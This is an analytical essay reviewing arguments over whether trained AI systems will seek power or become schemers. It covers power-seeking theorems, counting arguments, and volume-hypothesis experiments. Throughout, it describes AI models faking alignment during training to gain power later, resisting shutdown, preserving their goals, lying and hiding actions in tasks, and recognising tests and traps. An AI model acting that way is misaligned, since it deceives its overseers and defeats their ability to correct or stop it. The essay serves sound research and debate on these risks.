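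The defenders are right that a measure that ignores human beings will give friendly goals very little weight, but it will do the same to anything else that is specific and complicated. A measure that ignores English gives very little weight to readable strings of 1,000 letters, yet language models routinely write readable English, because training supplies the missing information. Critics give a biological example. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, probably very few would give it legs. But legs were useful, so natural selection favoured them, and most clever animals have them. Counting goals doesn't help to settle the main disagreement, which is whether training supplies enough information about what is good for people.

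Another argument relies on examples. A comment on the post *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* points out that every goal people have so far spelled out in detail for a superintelligence would very probably lead to catastrophe, and that people who tried hard to think of a safe one have failed. This is better evidence than a count of possible goals, but it covers only goals that people can spell out, and the goals that training produces aren't drawn from that list.

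### A theorem about most goals

Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that an AI with a randomly drawn goal could be dangerous, even though most goals have nothing to do with humans. The thesis is that some things, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals, help with almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

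The model has a finite number of states. In each state, the agent has actions that lead to other states, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. In the simplest version, the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters.

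Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach one of two other end states, A or B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, called permutations. An optimal agent goes to the state worth 3, which is shutdown in two permutations and A or B in the other four. Staying on is therefore optimal in 2/3 of the permutations.

The general proof swaps rewards. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A makes A best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours staying on, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on. The majority is strict because the arrangements in which B is best also favour staying on and are not among these partners. Turner and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, this works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning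 that states can be relabelled so that the smaller set becomes part of the larger. By "most" reward functions they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many reward functions. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state with no way out has a power of 1/2, and a free choice between two such states gives 2/3. Gaining power is usually optimal, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, a move leads to a state with more power than the alternative (3/4 against 2/3) but has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal.

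The theorem applies to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the distant future would tend to gather resources, leaving everyone else worse off.

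The principle of indifference enters only when somebody reads "2/3 of permutations" as "a probability of 2/3", which gives every permutation the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" relies on plain counting, and that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they say that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the theorem's conditions. They add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though this may be hard.

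### What counts as one state

In the example with three end states, we can replace shutdown with four harmless end states, each an idle routine, such as counting, that the agent can never leave. Four of the six end states are now harmless, so a harmless state is best in 4/6, or 2/3, of the permutations. By the same reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should now expect most agents to choose permanent idleness.

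The philosopher Thorstad (2026) makes this point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* with an example he calls Dreamland. It is a network of harmless states, each one step away from all the others, with no way out. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going in. The agent even gains power by entering, since a free choice among four states gives a power of 4/5.

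Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the prediction, developers can remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland. If they reject it, they will presumably say that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them all about equally. But then they have given up counting states. If the four harmless states in the small example always have the same reward, they count as one, and the figure for staying on returns to 2/3. If A and B also differ only in ways the agent doesn't care about, they count as one too, and the figure falls to 1/2, so the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided, as it did with "six" and "not six".

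An AI with goals about the outside world would plausibly see more difference between two futures it could build than between two ways of counting sheep. But that is an assumption about its goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require no such assumptions.

### What training changes

Thorstad's other objection would stand even if everyone agreed on the states. What an agent would do with permuted values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't just luck that he isn't one. If we include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 permutations, 18 of which rank a crime highest. A longer list of crimes would raise that share without making him any more likely to commit one. He argues that the same is true of an AI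 with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonably good training.

An obvious reply is that training may not fix an AI's goals precisely. Thorstad discusses several examples. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. In another, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple and that language models understand instructions much better. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

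The examples support his point about permutations. Training didn't shuffle the first agent's rewards at random. The agent valued keys because keys had gone together with success, and a careful observer might have predicted that. But a very powerful AI that cared about something close to human welfare could still do terrible harm, and that worry doesn't depend on counting permutations. GPT-4o's refusal is also fairly weak evidence, because a model that gives the right answer when asked about a case may still act differently in the middle of a task. So I think the objection is strong against the count, but much weaker against the fear that training will go wrong.

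### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence's desires are a random draw and asks what follows. He represents the desires by assigning a number to each complete way the world could go, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the AI better. He assumes that every world has the same expected number, that a world's number is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and that the numbers for different worlds are independent of one another.

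In any one-off decision, desires drawn like this are exactly as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. But when there are more than two options, some acts are more likely than others to come out best. If the values of worlds follow a normal distribution, the AI will lean towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome gets the value of a single world. An act that might lead to any of four equally likely worlds gets the average of four values, and averages vary less (here, half as much). Acts whose values vary more come out best more often, and also worst more often. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of coming out best, instead of a third each.

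The AI will also tend to keep its options open. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose from nine others tomorrow. If it cares only about which prize it gets, and its desires for the ten prizes are independent draws from the same distribution, today's prize is the best with probability 1/10, so the AI waits nine times out of ten. It will tend to keep its present desires for a similar reason. Suppose it can either choose freely between two prizes now or change its desires in a way that commits it to one of them. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If its desires for these three outcomes are also independent draws from the same distribution, there is a 2/3 chance that the best one requires keeping its present desires.

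Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, the other items on Bostrom's list. Keeping options open can even mean risking death. An AI with random desires will probably play a round of Russian roulette if surviving gives it another choice and the safe alternative doesn't. It also isn't clear that the biases make an AI more likely to kill people. A plan to wipe out humanity leaves a lot to chance because it depends on how people respond, and a world without other agents might offer fewer choices. Even if the biases make an action more likely, it can still be very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

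Critics object that we can't infer what the AI will do first from equal odds between any two complete plans. In the prize example, the AI is as likely as not to prefer today's prize to any single later one, yet it nearly always waits. If most of the plans that could turn out best begin with gathering resources, the AI will probably do that first. Gallow accepts that there may be more such plans, but he thinks they also tend to leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which bias would be stronger. Critics also doubt that the numbers for different worlds are independent, since an AI that likes a world with a trillion paperclips will surely like one with a trillion and one.

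Both objections seem right, and they make the result depend even more on details. Gallow has a natural way to spread probability over desires, but he knows of none for the decisions an AI might face. Several of his results depend on which decision it faces. He concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Turner has become more critical of the power-seeking theorems. In 2022 he extended them to agents that fall well short of optimal, provided that changing their goals would easily redirect them. He still finds the mathematics beautiful, and thinks we can learn something from the later results about agents that choose based on the outcomes they care about. But he regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems, and thinks focusing on optimal policies was a mistake. Another researcher had told him years earlier that an optimal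 policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that studying it would teach us little about real agents. Turner disagreed at the time, which he has since called a serious error.

His main complaint is that the original paper treated reward as what a trained agent seeks. In training, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters, and the resulting network need not seek reward. Counting reward functions is therefore the wrong way to estimate which goals a trained agent will have, even if everyone agrees on how to weight them.

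## The counting argument for scheming, and what should be counted

If reward functions are the wrong thing to count, one could instead count the networks that do well in training. Several researchers have argued that most of these would be schemers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned it high ratings is not a schemer, since it has no further plan. A schemer has to understand that people are training it, care about what happens after its training tasks, and expect that performing well now will help it achieve its goals later.

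### More ways to scheme

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) explains the count with an analogy about a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he is devoted to doing whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemer, follows it because he fears punishment, and what he really cares about could be anything.

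Hubinger assumes that training is so thorough that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. All three kinds of model then behave identically in training, so which one we get depends on inductive biases, a training method's tendencies to favour one solution over another when both fit the data. For example, if every red object in the training data has one shape and every blue object has another, a network could sort them by colour or by shape, but in practice it learns to use colour.

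According to Hubinger, there is essentially one way to be a Christ, because God's values are specific. There are more Luthers, since a Luther could rely on any of several equivalent Bibles, and vastly more Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about it in the long term. Hubinger also makes this argument using code length. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their code differs in length mainly because of the part that describes the goal. A Christ needs a full description of what the trainers want, which gets longer as they want more complicated things, while a Pascal's goal can be as short as "gold coins".

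But Pascals are slower, because they have to work out that obedience serves their real goal. Hubinger finds only modest hope in this, because the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to do badly on new data. Developers who selected for less computation would probably get worse models. He concludes that training favours schemers over honest models by default, but he doesn't know by how much. A modest change to training might close a gap of 10 bits (a factor of 2^10, or about a thousand), but a gap of 10,000 bits may require developers to rethink training altogether.

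Carlsmith sets out the argument in explicit steps:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model has to want gold coins, or the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes along with them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
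3. So, among the possible models that do well in training, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

He calls this the strict counting argument but doesn't rely on it. The last step treats every individual model as equally likely, but training might favour one class of models over another. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Indifference over restaurants gives a probability of 10/11 that Bob ate Chinese food last night, and indifference over the two cuisines gives 1/2. Neither figure is much use if Bob loves Mexican food.

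Carlsmith relies on a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters. He would give less weight to the idea that a model might game its training to get its developers a pay rise, because only one peculiar goal leads to that. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled, and he wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

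Even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals, training can still select one of the others. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories still build working cars. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If one step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. The steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. Carlsmith thinks something might, because schemers put effort into plotting that other models can put into the task, and because a long-term goal will sometimes reduce a model's reward until the model understands that it is in training.

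### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. To do well on examples it hasn't seen, a network must compute a fairly specific function, or mapping from inputs to outputs. A network that overfits, fitting its training examples but failing on new ones, can do almost anything on the new ones. There are therefore more networks that overfit, so the parallel argument concludes that we should expect training to produce one. In practice, trained networks usually do well on new examples.

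One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums (0 to 19,998), so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The network trained on 992 problems, and 19,999^99,999,008 of these functions get all 992 right. Only one of them is addition. A function picked uniformly at random from those that fit the training data would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right, but the network generalized to problems it hadn't seen.

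Other researchers have made networks that overfit badly by rewarding them for failing on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) were often close to those of good networks. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps that reduce error, and somehow avoids the bad settings.

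A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay applies the point to the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to one page of that material, an AI would aim at something other than what its developers trained it to aim at because there are "many ways to perform well in training". The commenter mentions an AI that was trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed this. The AI learned none of the countless strange goals that would also have fitted the new games.

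Carlsmith replied that counting can justify some worry while we know nothing about SGD's inductive biases, and that evidence about those biases can then outweigh it. On this view, it was reasonable to expect overfitting before the evidence came in. Many people did, and a popular 2006 textbook illustrated the danger with curves that pass through every data point but are wildly wrong in between. Belrose and Pope think the failure of this prediction discredits the hazy counting argument as well as the strict one.

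The comparison with overfitting shows that counting arguments can fail badly, but it is imperfect because a schemer doesn't overfit in the usual sense. A schemer would add four-digit numbers correctly in training, and in any new test that resembled training, because it avoids suspicion by answering correctly. So networks' ability to generalize is good evidence against an AI with a crude, broken goal, but much weaker evidence against a schemer.

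Belrose and Pope blame both arguments on the principle of indifference, which they reject. Even Huemer's version, which applies the principle only to whatever explains the rest, wouldn't justify counting goals on their view, because a "goal" is only a name for a pattern in what the AI does. It might justify counting goals if an AI kept its goal in a separate slot and the rest of the network worked out how to achieve whatever goal the slot held. The goal would then explain the behaviour, and one could count goals without counting behaviours. But they think such a slot is unlikely, because a network that is ready to pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that its actual task never requires.

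They also doubt that an explicit internal objective would work like a human desire. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, it would pick an odd one that happens to score well, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't blackmail the hospital's administrators. This seems right about the hospital system, but less clearly so about agents that companies train to pursue an objective over many steps. And if goals don't explain an AI's behaviour, anyone who accepts Huemer's rule should look for what does, which in a neural network is the parameters.

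### Functions or parameter settings

Hubinger replies that the overfitting parallel counts the wrong things. SGD finds a setting of the parameters rather than picking a function from a list, and many settings can produce the same function. Many computer programs can likewise do the same thing, since one can add any amount of junk to a program without changing what it does.

Suppose a network has 12 binary parameters and has to fit a few points that lie on a straight line. It computes the line whenever its first four parameters are 0110, whatever the other eight are, so 2^8 = 256 settings produce the line. Another 100 functions also pass through the points but behave arbitrarily elsewhere, and only one setting produces each of them. The line has a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, if we give each function equal weight, and 256/356, or about 72%, if we give equal weight to each setting that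 fits the points.

Real networks do have a simplicity bias, meaning that random settings produce a given simple function far more often than a given complex one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. But this doesn't show that simple functions are more likely as a group, because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. With 1,000 arbitrary functions instead of 100, the line's probability in the toy example drops to 256/1,256, or about 20%.

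In another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent under this way of counting. The fewer bits it takes to specify something, the more bits are free to vary, so more settings produce it. Addition takes fewer bits to specify than an arbitrary table of sums, so this way of counting doesn't predict overfitting. It may still predict scheming, because "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the next few bits, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness".

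It is unclear how much shorter the description of a schemer's goal would be. Carlsmith notes that a capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values whether or not it schemes, so the only saving is in specifying which concept its goal refers to. If a model has a million concepts, about 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so that is roughly the most that could be saved. The saving could be larger if what people want isn't a single concept in the model. Carlsmith guesses that the extra plotting a schemer has to do counts against scheming more than the saving counts for it, while Byrnes thinks the extra plotting may be almost no evidence against scheming in a very capable AI.

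Turner (2024) argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the counting argument for scheming provides roughly no evidence. In an exchange with Hubinger, he objected that the 2022 version of the argument didn't count parameter settings. It allowed for only one Christ (a model with the intended values), although endlessly many settings would give a network exactly those values. He also objected that nobody understands the parameters of real networks well enough to count the settings that produce schemers. Hubinger says the 2022 version was a high-level explanation, and he agrees with Turner's second objection. This is a large concession, because it means the right count can't be done in practice.

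A co-author of the overfitting parallel added that a correct calculation would weight settings by the distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters. That calculation wouldn't rely on indifference, because the weights would come from a known procedure, as they do when someone rolls a well-made die.

### Measuring the volumes

Researchers have made some progress on the easier question of how many of the parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. When parameters vary continuously, answering it means comparing volumes. According to the volume hypothesis, among the settings that fit, those that do well on new data take up far more volume than those that don't, so even guessing settings at random until one fit would usually produce a model that generalizes.

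Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, move a trained network's parameters in random directions until its outputs change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region where the outputs stay nearly the same, weighted by the distribution of starting parameters. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability of landing in that region by chance at about one in 10^360,000,000.

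They also compared an ordinary image classifier of 3.4 million parameters with a poisoned one. The poisoned network's region was larger for much of training, until about step 30,000, but ended up smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also measured only the region around each network, so bad regions could still take up more space in total if there are enough of them, like the 1,000 arbitrary functions in the toy example.

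*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several other tables together. Depth is the number of tables in the product, and width is the size of the inner ones. As width grows, random guessing does no better on new measurements than a single draw that ignores the data. As depth grows, random guessing approaches perfect generalization, and its probability of failure shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent generalizes in some of the wide cases, so volume can't explain its success there. The depth result needs strong assumptions, including that the hidden table has the simplest possible structure (rank one).

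Pakman and colleagues come closest to a literal count. Every parameter in their networks is either +1 or −1, so their smallest network, with 75,958 parameters, has 2^75,958 possible settings. That is too many to check, so they estimate how many of the settings that fit every training image reach each level of accuracy on 10,000 new images. They do this with a random walk that flips a few parameters at a time and avoids levels of accuracy it has already visited often. The images show handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) in ten categories, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

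The table shows the percentage accuracy of a typical setting that fits the training images, then that of a network trained with SGD, with SGD's lead in brackets.

| Images | Network | 30 training images | 300 training images | 600 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6 / 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0 / 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5 / 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9 / 80.0 (7.1) |
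| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7 / 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1 / 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1 / 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3 / 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5 / 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6 / 72.4 (6.8) |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0 / 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1 / 79.8 (11.7) |

Counting settings works much better here than counting functions. With 600 training images, a typical setting that fits them gets 66% to 77% of new images right, while a typical function that fits them would get about 10%. SGD still does better than random sampling, but its lead shrinks from 17–27 points with 30 images to 7–12 points with 600. But in three of the six cases the lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images, and SGD's own results often varied by several points between runs.

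All this work is about generalization in small models, and none of it measures goals. A schemer would label the new images correctly too.

### How likely is scheming without the count?

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the counting argument isn't enough to support a probability that low, which needs evidence of its own. They sketch some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues suggest that it can get away with it. They also argue that networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. That point is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Carlsmith thinks that evidence about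 SGD's biases is worth arguing for directly, which seems right, since it would matter whether or not the counting argument works.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 post, compares these arguments to Bertrand's chords. In the discussion of the post, its author accepts that a count is some evidence but thinks it should change our beliefs less the further it is from how developers train AI systems.

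Some arguments for scheming don't involve counting. Hubinger describes how training might produce a schemer. A model first picks up a rough goal, such as getting gold coins, and then learns how its training works. If a small change makes it care about gold coins forever, it has a reason to do exactly what its trainers want until it is free to collect them, so its performance jumps. Carlsmith doubts that SGD could make this change through tiny steps that each improve performance, but he doesn't rule it out.

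Observations of real models may be more informative. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw models lie, hide what they were doing and deceive outsiders during tasks. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested. These observations make it hard to argue that models lack the skills for scheming. But a model may deceive people because deception earned reward in training, or because researchers gave it a goal and put an obstacle in its way. Deception of either kind doesn't show that the model behaved well in training as part of a plan to gain power. Evidence of unprompted scheming would have to show that motive in a model that nobody had pushed towards it.

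Hubinger suggested in 2022 that developers should give models fake opportunities to misbehave. He expected this to catch some early schemers, but thought more capable ones would recognise the trap. He also thought that retraining a schemer after catching it might only make it more careful.
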